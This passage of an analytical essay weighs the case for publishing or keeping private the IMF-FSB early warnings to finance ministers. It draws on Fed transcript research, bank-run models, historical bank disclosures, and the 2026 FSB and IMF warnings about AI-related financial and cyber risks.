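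Brooks and colleagues wanted a short published document on the core findings, either on its own or as part of the *Global Financial Stability Report*. They were concerned that ministers, after 30 minutes of slides and with nothing on paper, had to understand the material, remember it and explain it to officials in their capitals. Several people in government and the private sector told them that market sensitivity did not justify publishing nothing.

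Zettelmeyer was more cautious and proposed including more officials but not the public. The heads of the two teams could give the presentation to ministers' deputies or other senior officials at the same time as the main session, and IMF senior staff could see it the following week. He also suggested an extra confidential meeting about financial tail risks, because the IMF's recent presentations had been more about politics and technology. The *Global Financial Stability Report* could not cover those risks fully, since it has to be safe to publish.

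The invented example of Country A shows how a warning might be divided into private and public versions. Ministers would hear the whole chain of losses, with names and figures. The public version would say that some banks have lent heavily to countries with credit booms and that supervisors should check whether they could absorb the losses. Officials in Country C, who may not have attended the private presentation, would learn that they ought to find out where their country's credit comes from. A few years later the IMF could release the full presentation, and outsiders could compare it with what happened.

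The IMF already releases some confidential records after a delay. *Transparency and the IMF*, a Brookings article from early in Christine Lagarde's time as managing director, reports that the IMF had recently cut the waiting period for its Executive Board minutes from five years to three. A similar rule for the exercise would answer Stiglitz's worry that the right moment never comes, because the date would be fixed in advance.

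The rule could cover only what the IMF and the FSB had presented, since nobody takes minutes of the ministers' replies. It might also lead staff to remove the more daring parts of their work, knowing that people would read it in three years. Stiglitz warned that officials have a reason to write less down when written material is open to the public. Zettelmeyer had a similar fear that merging the IMF and FSB presentations could rob the exercise of its "freshness and edginess".

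People who favour publishing some warnings and keeping others private accept that some would be dangerous to publish, so someone must decide which. Critics of secrecy will object that the officials with the most to hide would make that decision. The best reply is to set a fixed release date and allow appeals to an independent body, as the campaigners proposed for other documents.

Defenders of privacy also object that traders could guess the missing names. If only a few countries' banks lend to Country A, even a vague public warning may identify Country B. But traders will often already have the underlying facts, as Robinson's point about the risk tables suggests. The remaining danger is that they would take a known weakness more seriously once the IMF had mentioned it.

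### What the evidence would have to settle

Part of this disagreement is about values. Stiglitz doubted that openness and economic stability conflict, but said he would choose openness if they did. That choice means accepting some financial damage to keep the public informed, which someone who gives priority to preventing crises would reject. Most of the other arguments depend on three questions of fact.

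One question is whether privacy makes people more candid, both the staff who write the warnings and the ministers who respond. Robinson heard that some ministers were uncomfortable or defensive about risks even in the closed session. Privacy therefore does not guarantee frankness, but the same ministers might have said even less in public. If the private warnings are no franker than the published reports, Lipsky's main reason for keeping them private is much weaker.

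Another question is whether publishing a warning does harm, and which details cause it. The proposal to publish a general summary and withhold names and figures assumes that those details cause most of the harm. If a general warning can also start a panic, publishing the summary is not safe. There is much less reason to keep anything private if even warnings that name countries and banks do little damage.

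The last question is whether private warnings change what governments do. Stephen Cecchetti, then chief economic adviser at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, was doubtful about warnings of any kind and told the Istanbul seminar that they were "unlikely to be heeded", GlobalMarkets reported. Like Ghosh and colleagues, he thought early action would be unpopular. Defenders of privacy have to show that ministers will act without public pressure, and advocates of publication have to show that voters would support early action while the boom is still making them richer.

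## Does privacy make the warnings more candid?

John Lipsky defended secrecy mainly on the grounds that people would speak more frankly. Without minutes of the ministers' remarks, outsiders can hardly check whether this happens. They can learn more about the IMF staff's analysis from Zettelmeyer, who judged it to be of a high standard in the presentations from 2013 to 2017 and found that it often reached ministers before the IMF published anything comparable.

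### Five warnings and their public counterparts

Zettelmeyer disclosed five warnings as examples of the team getting ahead of its colleagues. The last column of the table shows what the IMF was telling the public, according to Zettelmeyer and Robinson.

| Round | Private warning | What the IMF was publishing |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Advanced economies could stagnate for a long time | Stagnation became a focus of the *World Economic Outlook* much later |
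| April 2013 | The United States could mishandle its exit from easy monetary policy and hurt emerging markets | The *World Economic Outlook* forecast was for limited and temporary damage |
| October 2013 | China's economy could slow | A slowdown was part of one downside scenario; clearer warnings followed six months later |
| October 2014 | A crisis could start among wealth managers | The *Global Financial Stability Report* had covered such risks since April 2014, but in less depth until 2015 |
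| April 2015 | A growing trade deficit could make the United States more protectionist | Protectionism was among the risks in the *Global Financial Stability Report* of October 2016 |

The April 2015 warning is the best evidence of candour in the exercise. It concerned politics in the United States, the IMF's largest shareholder, whose representatives were entitled to be in the room. Before 2008, many IMF staff believed there were limits to how far they could criticise large shareholders. The same danger did not appear among the risks in the *Global Financial Stability Report* until eighteen months after the warning.

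In two other cases, the private warnings were less far ahead of the IMF's public reports than the list suggests. Robinson compared the IMF's documents from September and October 2013 and found a Chinese slowdown in the *World Economic Outlook* as well. In the October *Global Financial Stability Report*, staff called rapid lending by China's shadow banks a key vulnerability. A year later, when ministers heard about wealth managers, readers of the public report could already learn that a run on an investment fund might disrupt US markets, though ministers got a fuller analysis.

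The history behind the April 2013 case is more complicated than simple private frankness. Most of the standard economic models showed that other countries would gain if the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, raised interest rates in response to growing American demand. Early that year, the Early Warning Group began to study what could go wrong. According to Robinson, this set off an intense argument between economists who believed the models and others who feared that markets would panic and push interest rates too high. Ministers heard the worried economists' view, while the *World Economic Outlook* gave the public the more optimistic one.

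The optimists sincerely thought the danger was small, and some staff also pointed out that the *World Economic Outlook* was not meant to cover tail risks. So ministers did hear a bolder warning, but the IMF had not necessarily kept it from the public because it was too sensitive. Part of it even appeared in a note for the G20 that April, one of a series that the IMF later publishes, in which staff warned that the money flowing into emerging markets could suddenly stop.

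The private warning was also wrong about timing. In April the IMF presented the danger as a medium-term one, which gave the ministers who heard it little reason to hurry. Investors took fright the next month, after Fed chair Ben Bernanke's testimony to Congress on 22 May.

### Six near-crises

Zettelmeyer gave the *Global Financial Stability Report* a harder test. No major regional or global financial crisis occurred between 2013 and 2017, but six events unsettled markets badly enough that they might have led to one. The test was whether IMF staff had raised the possibility of each event in the report in the previous two or three years, even if they hadn't predicted its date.

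The events were:

- the turmoil in emerging markets after Bernanke's testimony in May 2013
- the collapse of commodity prices in 2014 and 2015
- Greece's near-exit from the euro in July 2015
- the falls in Chinese shares and the Chinese currency in 2015
- the drop in advanced countries' share prices in early 2016
- the British vote to leave the European Union in June 2016

Staff had properly flagged only the share price falls of early 2016, having warned repeatedly that prices were stretched. They had mentioned a British exit from the EU just before the referendum, but analysed its possible effects on the financial system only afterwards. Zettelmeyer called the failure to flag the fall in commodity prices "inexcusable". Emerging markets have had hundreds of crises since the 1820s, typically after global borrowing conditions tightened or commodity prices fell. Staff had concentrated on the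 risk of tighter borrowing conditions and ignored the risk of falling commodity prices.

It would be unfair to compare this one success in six with the five good private warnings, because Zettelmeyer picked those warnings to show the team at its best, whereas the six events were determined by what happened. The IMF usually covered only one or two dangers in each private presentation, and nobody has published a count of its misses or false alarms.

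A fairer test is how many of the six events the disclosed warnings anticipated. They clearly covered the turmoil of 2013. The warning about China's economy might also count for the market falls of 2015, although a slowing economy is not the same as a stock market crash. None of the five examples dealt with commodity prices, Greece, the British referendum or the share price falls of early 2016. Ministers may have heard about some of these in presentations that remain secret. On the disclosed record alone, the private team anticipated one or two of the six, which is hardly better than the public report.

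The commodity collapse also shows that the IMF can overlook a danger without being afraid to publish it. The staff's confidential list of global risks in September 2013 included a sustained fall in commodity prices, rated "low". Staff discussed the same possibility publicly that year in special sections of the *World Economic Outlook*, but did not think it important enough to put among the main risks.

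In other areas the *Global Financial Stability Report* was blunt enough to annoy governments, so publication evidently does not stop the IMF from criticising large economies. Officials in China and some euro area countries told the evaluators that the report was too alarmist. "It cries wolf when there are no wolves and misses the bear," one European official complained. A private-sector economist, apparently praising it, called it "atypically hard hitting for the Fund". Some officials wanted to review findings about their own countries before publication, but Zettelmeyer opposed this because it would compromise the report's independence.

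Publication somewhat limits what staff can write, since the report has to be safe to release, but the disclosed examples do not show what staff leave out for this reason. None of them named a weak bank or a government about to run out of money, the kinds of warning that would be most dangerous to print.

### Secrecy or freedom from review

The team may instead be bold because it is free from internal review, which Zettelmeyer gave as one reason the presentations were so unusual for an organisation like the IMF. If that is the main reason for the team's boldness, the IMF could make its public reports bolder by exempting them from internal review too.

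Staff accounts of their work support this explanation. Robinson asked senior IMF officials why junior colleagues seemed reluctant to speak their minds. One suggestion was that supervisors censored work in advance to avoid trouble in the review, which tended to stifle new ideas. In the IMF's 2013 staff survey, fewer than one in five professional staff below management level agreed that employees could challenge traditional ways of doing things, compared with 58% in the most senior grades. More than half of the junior group also said they felt encouraged to find better ways of working, which seems to contradict their first answer. Someone suggested to Robinson that new work was welcome as long as it supported existing positions.

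These people worried more about their managers than about newspapers. Secrecy would not have helped them if the same managers had reviewed the document.

The FSB's half of the exercise suggests that a private audience is not enough to produce bold warnings. Ministers hear it in the same closed room as the IMF's half, but national officials vet it first, and it stayed much closer to published reports. The comparison is rough because the FSB has a different job and, according to Robinson, gave priority to unfinished financial reforms.

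Two of the IMF's public documents differ in a similar way. Between April 2014 and April 2015, staff warned with increasing urgency in the *Global Financial Stability Report* that US lenders were relaxing their standards for loans to companies. The IMF team that monitors the United States gave the subject less weight in its own reports and dropped it in 2015, because it thought its colleagues were exaggerating. Both groups wrote for publication, so publicity cannot explain the difference. Zettelmeyer argued that a team assigned to one country knows more of the detail but is also more likely to adopt the views of that country's officials.

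The IMF's country reports show signs of timidity. An internal review in 2008 found that only about 36% of them discussed the risks to the forecast satisfactorily. The faults included long lists without priorities, a preference for the most obvious risks and too much hedging. Robinson checked 32 reports from the last quarter of 2013 and found improvement. Every report had a table of risks, but staff left about a third of the key risks out of their concluding appraisals. They blamed word limits and the number of subjects they had to cover. They also said that some governments would not discuss particularly sensitive risks with them, even though those talks are private.

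All this makes freedom from review look at least as important as secrecy, but the two may be hard to separate. The IMF's managers can let a small team present unreviewed ideas partly because nobody will quote them the next day as official policy. If the presentation were public, governments would complain about mistakes, and managers would probably bring the review back. The obvious test would be a published report by an equally independent team, but neither Zettelmeyer nor Robinson describes one.

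### What the privacy was used for

Candour also depends on the choice of subject. Between October 2016 and April 2018, the IMF devoted its presentations to politics, technology, fragmentation and declining trust. Zettelmeyer thought the change might well be justified, since politics and technology were creating new dangers. But it meant that staff no longer focused, even in private, on the financial risks too sensitive to discuss fully in public.

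This weakens the argument that the warnings should be secret to prevent bank runs. A presentation about new technology is unlikely to make depositors withdraw their money. Political subjects can need privacy for another reason, because an international official who speculates in public about a member's elections may seem to be interfering in them. But the IMF could address this diplomatic concern by leaving a few passages out of what it publishes.

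The ministers did not always make full use of the privacy either. Robinson heard that some were defensive in the closed session, understandably, since a minister who admits to a banking problem there has to trust about 80 people to keep it private.

### The Fed's forgotten transcripts

The Fed has accidentally provided better evidence about conversation. Its Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, has 19 members, 12 of whom vote at any one time. Starting in the 1970s, staff taped the meetings to help them write the minutes. Members believed that staff later erased the tapes. Staff did record over them, but first they typed out almost every word and kept a copy of the transcript.

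Most members learned about these copies in October 1993, when Congressman Henry Gonzalez was pressing the Fed to be more open. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after five years, and members could expect the same rule for future meetings, which the Fed formally adopted in February 1995. Researchers can therefore compare what the same people said before and after they expected their words to become public.

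Alan Greenspan, the Fed's chair, had told Congress that people would stop testing half-formed ideas and that the record would become "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

*Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008) tested this fear with transcripts from 1989 to 1997. Official votes were of little use because members usually voted with the chair even when they had argued for something else. In *The FOMC* (2005), Meade put the rate of official dissent at 7.5% and the rate of disagreement over short-term interest rates in the discussion at about 30%. The University of Texas' *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025) describes the same pattern of widespread disagreement behind a united front and attributes it largely to the chair's power.

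The researchers therefore looked at what members said. Greenspan proposed an interest rate and then asked the others for their views, so the researchers could record whether each one agreed. The data contained 1,205 such opinions. After 1993 members became less likely to voice disagreement, even when the researchers allowed for the state of the economy, according to their VoxEU article. Their 2004 working paper with the same title had found the effect both for the current interest rate and for the committee's leaning on future changes.

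Much else changed between the years before and after 1993, which weakens a comparison of the two periods. The economy recovered from a recession, and a quieter period may have given members less to argue about. In *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018) therefore compared members of the same committee with one another, so that anything affecting the whole meeting, such as a recession, would cancel out. They expected newcomers to react most strongly to publication, since outsiders knew little about their ability and a foolish remark could do more damage to their reputations.

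They studied the 19 members serving when the news broke, from four years before it to four years after. A computer sorted the words in the transcripts into 40 topics, such as inflation or trade. The researchers also separated each meeting's economic discussion, in which members presented views they had prepared over several weeks, from its policy discussion, in which members responded to Greenspan's proposal with less preparation.

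The table gives the main changes as percentages of the average before November 1993. The last column compares newcomers with colleagues who had 20 more years of experience at the Fed.

| What the researchers measured | Average change | Extra change for newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers quoted in the economic discussion | +53% | +48% |
| Share of the economic discussion spent on data | No clear change | +24% |
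| Numbers quoted in the policy discussion | +45% | +78% |
| Separate statements in the policy discussion | −16% | −34% |
| Questions in the policy discussion | −29% | −52% |
| Estimated chance of not dissenting | No clear change | +3.5% |

Greenspan was partly right. Members spoke for longer in the policy discussion but asked fewer questions and interrupted each other less, so the meeting became more like a series of speeches. Newcomers withdrew from the argument more than veterans did and kept to a narrower range of topics. The average number of statements may have fallen partly because the Fed's staff began lightly editing the transcripts after 1993 and might have removed short remarks. Editing is less likely to explain why newcomers changed more than veterans at the same meetings.

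But losing privacy also had a benefit that Greenspan had not mentioned. Members, especially newcomers, brought more figures to the meetings. In the economic discussion, newcomers also raised topics that their colleagues were not discussing, which is consistent with their doing more research beforehand. People take more care over what they say when they expect an audience, and committee members had taken less care when their discussions were private.

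The evidence about dissent is weaker than the evidence about questions. The 3.5% figure is estimated from the topics members discussed, because those who disagreed with Greenspan tended to choose different ones. When Hansen and colleagues instead used the disagreements Meade had recorded by reading the transcripts, newcomers again seemed to dissent less, but the difference could have been due to chance.

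The researchers also checked whether newcomers had already been changing before the transcripts came to light. They repeated the analysis as if the news had broken in October 1990. Only one result was statistically significant, a difference in the number of words newcomers spoke in the policy discussion, and the actual news had no such effect. The main findings therefore do not seem to continue an older trend.

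Hansen and colleagues measured influence to weigh the better preparation against the duller debate. They treated a member as influential if other members later took up the same topics, much as a search engine ranks a web page by the links to it. Newcomers gained influence after 1993, and their effect on what Greenspan talked about at the following meeting rose by 2% to 12%, depending on the method. The researchers concluded that the gain in information was probably larger than the loss. They did not claim that interest rate decisions improved, and their measure cannot show whether the newcomers were right.

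Greenspan also talked privately to some members before meetings, so part of the argument may have happened off the record. He talked mostly to the governors, who worked in the same buildings in Washington. When the researchers left the governors out, their main results became stronger.

### From the Fed to the exercise

The Fed's experience bears mostly on whether to keep and release a record of the ministers' conversation. The session depends on ministers asking each other questions, and the Fed's members cut back on questions most. Ministers might react even more strongly, because they answer to voters and parliaments, and a careless remark about a bank could cause trouble if it leaked before any five-year delay had passed.

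The IMF's presentation is more like the Fed's economic discussion, because staff prepare it well in advance. If the comparison holds, a promise to release the presentation after several years might lead them to check their evidence more carefully. The Bank of England separates prepared statements from free debate in its interest rate meetings. In 2015 it committed to publishing, after eight years, transcripts of the second day, when members read prepared statements. It does not publish the first day's free debate. Hansen and colleagues thought this was a sensible way to get the benefit of publicity without most of the drawbacks.

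The comparison is not exact, because Fed members speak under their own names and have reputations as economists to protect, while the IMF's First Deputy Managing Director presents the work of a team that the public doesn't know. Fed members also have to agree on an interest rate, which may push them towards the chair's view, whereas the ministers have nothing to decide. More careful preparation could itself make the warnings tamer, since staff who expect outsiders to check their work may add more figures and leave out dangers they have no figures for.

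Releasing the presentation after a delay would still threaten candour much less than a transcript of the ministers' discussion would. Ministers who disliked having a transcript could read out statements in the main session and save their frank remarks for the smaller breakfast the next morning.

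## Do public warnings cause the harm they describe?

Jean-Pierre Landau's fear that a published warning might set off a crisis rests on the logic of a bank run. Economists usually explain bank runs with a model that Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig published in 1983. Depositors can ask for their money back at any time, but borrowers take years to repay the bank.

### A bank run in numbers

A hypothetical bank has 100 depositors with $1,000 each. It has promised $1,000 to anyone who withdraws today and $1,050 to anyone who waits a year. It holds $20,000 in cash, and its loans will bring in $90,000 next year. If everyone waits, the bank will have $110,000 and owe $105,000, so it is solvent.

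But if the bank needs money quickly, it can sell all its loans for only $60,000. Each dollar it raises this way costs it $1.50 of next year's income. The first 20 people to withdraw do no damage, because the bank pays them from its cash. After that, every withdrawal forces the bank to sell loans and leaves less for those who stay.

| Depositors who leave today | Each leaver gets | Each stayer gets next year |
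|---|---|---|
| 10 | $1,000 | $1,050 |
| 30 | $1,000 | $1,050 |
| 40 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 50 | $1,000 | $900 |
| 60 | $1,000 | $750 |
| 80 | $1,000 | $0 |
| 100 | $800 on average | nobody stays |

A depositor should withdraw if they expect more than 40% of depositors to do so, and stay if they expect fewer. Either expectation can come true if enough people share it. If all 100 depositors try to withdraw, the first 80 in the queue empty the bank and the last 20 get nothing.

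Suppose 15 depositors work out that the bank could not raise cash quickly, and they withdraw. The bank pays them and carries on. If the IMF publishes the same fact, all 100 depositors learn it, and each knows that the others have read it too. Someone who would have expected 15 withdrawals may now expect 50 and therefore withdraw. If the others reason the same way, they receive an average of $800 from a bank that could have paid them $1,050.

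Governments have two standard remedies. If an insurer guarantees every deposit in full, no depositor loses by staying and the tipping point disappears. If the central bank lends cash against the bank's loans, the bank does not have to sell them cheaply. But insurance usually doesn't cover large deposits or loans from other financial firms, and depositors who hear about the central bank's help may take it as a reason to leave.

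### Naming a bank and describing a weakness

If one of ten banks has this weakness and the IMF says so without naming it, a depositor who knows nothing else should put the chance that it is their own bank at 10%. Moving to another bank does not help, because the chance there is also 10%. If the IMF names the bank, its depositors know they are at risk and have nine safer banks to choose from. They can also be fairly sure that its other depositors will withdraw their money.

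A general warning, such as the one the European Systemic Risk Board published in 2022, is therefore usually safer than naming a weak bank, but in a panic it may be worse. If one bank in ten is weak and frightened lenders can't tell which, they may withdraw from all ten and buy government bonds. Publishing the name would then protect the other nine, and the weak bank might also survive if the government had money ready to rescue it.

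### The newspaper lists of 1932

In 1932 the US government accidentally created a good test of what happens when struggling banks are publicly named. The Reconstruction Finance Corporation (RFC), a new government agency, began lending to such banks on 2 February. The public knew about the agency but not who its borrowers were. On 21 July the House of Representatives voted to require lists of the borrowers, and on 22 August the *New York Times* printed the first one. It covered only the last eleven days of July, so it left out many banks that had borrowed earlier.

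Anbil (2018), in *Managing stigma during a financial crisis*, found that depositors withdrew more from banks on the early lists than from banks left off them. A 2015 draft of that research put the loss at 5–7% of the ratio of deposits to assets, according to Vossmeyer (2016), in *Analysis of Stigma and Bank Behavior*. That is a substantial loss for a weak bank, but far smaller than the collapse in the invented example. In the working paper version, *Managing Stigma during a Financial Crisis* (2017), Anbil reported that the stigma wore off for the first banks named once later lists had named others.

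Vossmeyer used the RFC's index cards for five states to count the applications that arrived each day. Before newspapers published the first list, an average of 3.45 banks a day applied for the first time. From then until federal deposit insurance began, the average was 0.60. Total requests fell much less, from 4.71 to 4.03 a day, because banks that were already borrowing kept applying. Many of them were already on the lists and had less to lose.

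Some of this fall would have happened anyway, because the later period includes the banking collapse of early 1933 and the supply of first-time applicants shrinks as more banks apply. But using a statistical model, Vossmeyer found that the drop came with the newspaper publication, with little change after the House vote a month earlier. She estimated that publication raised the chance of a day with no new applicants by 23 percentage points. The RFC's rejection rate had not risen, so fear of refusal doesn't explain the drop.

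Many of the stronger banks could borrow instead from the Federal Reserve, which still kept its loans confidential. Anbil and Vossmeyer (2019), in *The Quality of Banks at Stigmatized Lending Facilities*, found that after the leak only weaker banks used the RFC, while stronger ones chose the confidential lender. This made the stigma more accurate, since an RFC borrower was now more likely to be in trouble. Banks have remained wary of emergency loans. The New York Fed wrote in a post excerpted by Crane Data that a lack of borrowing had "plagued" the Fed's own emergency lending for decades, probably because banks fear looking weak.

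Researchers don't all agree about the effects of publishing the lists in 1932. Vossmeyer cites a 2001 study by Joseph Mason that found positive effects among banks belonging to the Federal Reserve system. But taken together, the studies support Joseph Stiglitz's exception for weak banks, since governments might stop asking the World Bank for help if it exposed those banks. The greater harm from the lists was probably that they deterred banks from asking for help.

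Anbil concluded that an emergency lender should never reveal its borrowers' names. But the lists of borrowers appeared within weeks or months of the loans, while the banks were still fragile, so the evidence supports secrecy during a crisis better than permanent secrecy.

### Northern Rock and the loans nobody heard about

Northern Rock was a British mortgage lender that got only about a quarter of its funding from ordinary savers. It borrowed most of the rest from investors in financial markets, who stopped lending to it in August 2007. The Bank of England agreed to provide emergency support. Officials planned to announce the support along with an assurance that the bank was solvent, but the BBC reported it first, on the evening of 13 September.

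Savers were queuing outside the branches the next morning. They had reason to worry, because British deposit insurance at the time covered only the first £2,000 in full and 90% of the next £33,000, so someone with £35,000 in the bank could lose £3,300. The queues continued despite the official assurance and ended after the government promised on 17 September to guarantee the deposits. The government nationalised the bank the following February.

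Professional lenders had run from Northern Rock a month before the leak, so the leak did not create the bank's weakness. But it made the help look like a sign of danger and forced the government to promise much more than it had planned. Private arrangements are risky because, if they leak, the public hears the bad news before anyone has prepared the remedy and may suspect officials of hiding something worse.

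In October 2008 the Bank of England secretly lent Royal Bank of Scotland and HBOS, another large lender, £61.6 billion at the peak. It revealed the loans only in November 2009, after the banks had repaid them, and no run followed. Lloyds had bought HBOS in the meantime, and its shareholders later sued because nobody had told them about the loans before they voted on the purchase. They lost the case, but the secrecy that protected HBOS's depositors had also kept a material fact from Lloyds shareholders.

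### When naming banks helped

In early 2009, investors doubted almost every large American bank. The government responded with a stress test of the 19 largest, in which supervisors estimated how much each would lose in a deeper recession. On 7 May they published each bank's results. The projected losses totaled about $600 billion over two years, and supervisors told ten of the banks to raise a combined $75 billion of capital.

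No run followed, although under the run model this disclosure should have been dangerous. The government had promised beforehand to supply the capital if a bank could not raise it elsewhere, so investors learned both the size of each capital shortfall and how it would be filled. Most of the ten banks then raised the money from private sources.

In *The Information Value of the Stress Test* (2014), Donald Morgan, Stavros Peristiani and Vanessa Savino used bank share prices to show that investors had largely guessed which banks would need capital but not how much. Banks with unexpectedly large capital gaps lost value when the results came out. So publishing the figures hurt some shareholders but did not start a panic among depositors.

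It is hard to say how much of the calm came from openness, because the Federal Reserve was also lending heavily and share prices had been rising since March. Europe's first published stress test, which covered 91 banks in July 2010, shows that disclosure alone is not enough to calm investors. The Irish banks passed, but their losses helped force Ireland to seek a rescue in November, which gave investors reason to doubt the next set of results.

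The main difference from 1932 was preparation. Depositors could learn from the RFC's lists which banks had needed help, but not whether the help was sufficient, and there was no federal deposit insurance. The 2009 results included a figure for each bank's shortfall and came with a promise to fill it. A warning from the exercise about a named bank would therefore be much safer to publish once someone had agreed to pay for any shortfall. The IMF and the FSB cannot make that promise because they have no authority over a member's budget.

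### What happens when central banks warn in general terms

Most public warnings don't name weak banks. Many central banks describe weaknesses in the financial system in their financial stability reports, which are national versions of the IMF's *Global Financial Stability Report*. *Central Bank Communication on Financial Stability* (Born, Ehrmann and Fratzscher, 2014) covers more than 1,000 of these reports and related speeches from 37 central banks over 14 years. It compares how share prices moved after each one with how they would probably have moved without it, a difference known as an abnormal return.

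Optimistic official reports raised share prices, possibly for a long time, while pessimistic ones were typically not followed by a measurable fall. This is nearly the opposite of what defenders of secrecy fear. The earlier working paper, Born (2011), also found that markets tended to become less volatile after a report.

A later study of Britain found even less reaction. *Have FSRs got news for you?* (Harris, Karadotchev and colleagues, 2019) looked at 73 listed banks and other financial firms and found no abnormal returns, on average, when the Bank of England published its report, probably because investors could predict both the report's tone and the policies announced in it.

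These results are reassuring about the kind of material central banks already publish. But the writers have usually removed anything that might cause a run, so the results don't show what unedited reports would have done. *Communication for financial crisis prevention* (Fell, Gardó and colleagues, 2024), a review of 20 years of the European Central Bank's reports, warned that central banks must take care not to trigger risks by overstating them. Publication would also look harmless on average even if one report in 1,000 started a bank run.

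Born and colleagues also found that speeches affected share prices more during the crisis of 2007–10 than in calm periods. Similarly, Anastasiou, Bratis and colleagues (2026) found in *Words That Move Markets* that the cost of insuring against default by euro area banks responded more to the tone of the European Central Bank's president in turbulent periods. A report comes out on a fixed date whether or not anything is wrong, but when a governor decides to speak during a crisis, people may reasonably wonder why.

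So a general warning on a regular date in calm times seems to do little harm. This supports the proposal by Brooks and colleagues to publish a short version of the exercise's findings on schedule twice a year. It gives much less support to publishing the full slides during a crisis.

### Wolves, bears and snakes

If markets barely react to public warnings, there is less reason to fear that the warnings will cause a panic, but they may also be useless because nobody is listening. Fell and colleagues noted that false alarms damage a central bank's credibility and that warning too often can weaken the sense of urgency.

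The European official who complained that the IMF "cries wolf" was making this charge. Zettelmeyer, who recorded the complaint, thought it unfair. In his version of the fable, IMF staff try to work out whether a wolf, a bear or a snake might be hiding in the bushes, and do not claim that one is about to attack. But he accepted that the staff would deserve some blame if they warned of the same animal for years and a different one came out.

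According to Zettelmeyer's list, a corporate debt crisis in China was among the top concerns in eight of the ten reports from 2013 to 2017. No such crisis occurred in those years, while the fall in commodity prices caught the staff unprepared. A reader could easily have concluded that the IMF was worrying about the wrong risk.

The absence of a crisis proves little, though. An event with a 5% chance of happening each year has an 81% chance of not happening in four years, so someone who honestly warns of it every six months will probably look foolish for the whole period.

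Zettelmeyer suggested a better way to catch exaggeration. IMF staff usually describe both a shock and the damage it would do, so if the shock comes, evaluators can check whether the damage was as bad as described. He found one such case in 2015 and 2016, when foreign investment in emerging markets dropped about as sharply as in 2008–09 after commodity prices collapsed and Chinese markets fell. Readers of the staff's earlier reports would have expected havoc in countries whose companies had borrowed heavily in foreign currency. Several of these countries went into recession, but there was no crisis like those of the late 1990s.

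Zettelmeyer did not know whether the staff had overstated the weakness or governments had built up enough reserves to cope. He thought the warnings had been reasonable given the information available. He rejected the charge that the report was excessively alarmist and considered its reputation for candour worth defending.

Privacy does not solve this problem, because ministers who hear about two or three unlikely disasters every six months may grow as tired of them as newspaper readers do. When warnings are public, anyone can at least count how often they were wrong, as Zettelmeyer did.

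### The FSB chair's letter of August 2026

The FSB has recently been willing to give blunt warnings in public. Its chair, Andrew Bailey, sent a letter to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors on Friday 28 August 2026 (Vasques, 2026, *New AI models pose growing threat to the global economy, Bailey warns*). The FSB published the letter the following Monday, as the ministers began a two-day meeting in North Carolina.

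Bailey's most immediate concern was that frontier AI (the most capable models) could change the speed, scale and cost of cyberattacks. An attack on one of the few technology companies that serve many banks could weaken confidence in the whole system. Bailey asked firms to "prepare for more severe scenarios", including disruption at several firms at once (Martin, 2026, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*). The FSB (2026) said governments should support the safe release of AI models.

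The other main warning was about leverage, or borrowing to magnify investment returns. Regulation Tomorrow's *Risks arising from frontier AI models* (2026), a summary of the letter, lists leveraged hedge funds and exchange-traded funds. It also describes growing investments between AI companies and the cloud providers that supply their computing power.

Leverage brings back some of the logic of a bank run. An ordinary shareholder can wait for prices to recover, but a borrower may not be able to. Suppose a fund owns $100 million of shares and borrowed $75 million to buy them, so its shares are worth four times its own money. If prices fall by 10%, its shares are worth $90 million and its own money shrinks to $15 million. To return to four to one, it must sell $30 million of shares. That pushes prices down further and forces other borrowers to sell, so each has a reason to sell before the others.

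Bailey's warning was frank about how a crash might spread, but much of it was not new. In July the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) had already said that leverage in equity markets had increased and that a narrow set of AI-related companies was driving prices. The FSB's April letter had also warned that several shocks could occur at once.

### The IMF's report of October 2026

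The *Global Financial Stability Report* of 13 October contained more figures, and Vamvakidis and Wu (2026) summarised the report on the IMF's blog in *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*. IMF staff had examined 14 "circular" deals made since 2023, in which AI companies and their suppliers finance one another. The deals involved about $300 billion in equity and $650 billion in debt, in exchange for $1.4 trillion in promised future revenue. If a company at the centre of these deals got into trouble, its backers could lose their investment and the sales they expected, and the debt would also lose value.

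The staff also tested the world's banks against a severe downturn and found that banks holding 22% of global banking assets would end up with less capital than regulators require, up from 18% a year earlier. Vamvakidis and Wu did not name the banks, so the public learned how large the problem was without depositors being given a particular bank to run from. The divided version of the Country A warning would do much the same.

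They handled cyberattacks in a similar way. In more than 70% of reported cases in 2026, attackers exploited a software flaw before the provider had much time to fix it, more than double the share in 2021. That figure is alarming, but it does not help an attacker the way a description of an unrepaired flaw would.

A year earlier, in its October 2025 report, the IMF had written that the apparent calm in markets "masks a degree of complacency". Readers in 2026 therefore got a more detailed version of a familiar warning, which was less likely than a new one to cause panic or to change what anyone did.

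### Did either warning move markets?

Nobody has established that either warning moved markets, and it would be hard to do so. Suppose bank shares typically rise or fall by 1.5% a day for unrelated reasons. If a warning lowers them by 0.5%, nobody can distinguish its effect from ordinary movement. Averaging over 100 warnings would reduce the typical noise to 0.15% and make the effect visible. Born and colleagues could average in this way because they had hundreds of publications to compare, but there was only one letter in August and one report in October.

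The timing makes the effect of Bailey's letter harder to judge. London's stock market was closed for a public holiday on the day the FSB published it, so investors could not trade British bank shares there until Tuesday. By then the G20 meeting was under way and they had other news to consider. Ministers had also been in possession of the letter since Friday.

The IMF announced the release schedule for its October report in advance. The page for the *Global Financial Stability Report, October 2026* (2026) shows that two chapters came out on 6 and 8 October and the main one on 13 October at 10:15 a.m. in Bangkok. That was 11:15 p.m. on 12 October in New York, so Asian investors could trade on it hours before the New York Stock Exchange opened. The day before the main chapter came out, Basar (2026), in *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins*, reported another FSB warning about government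 bonds, private credit and AI. On the same day as its stability report, the IMF also raised its forecast for world growth in 2026 by 0.1 percentage points to 3.1%, according to a story for China's Xinhua news agency, *IMF呼吁采取行动防范三大金融稳定风险* (耿 and 刘, 2026). The better growth forecast could have hidden the effect of the report's warnings.

A fall in AI shares weeks after the IMF's warning would be even weaker evidence that the warning caused harm. The IMF warned of a correction because it saw signs that one was possible, and investors could see the same signs. Prices might have fallen on the same day even if the IMF had published nothing.

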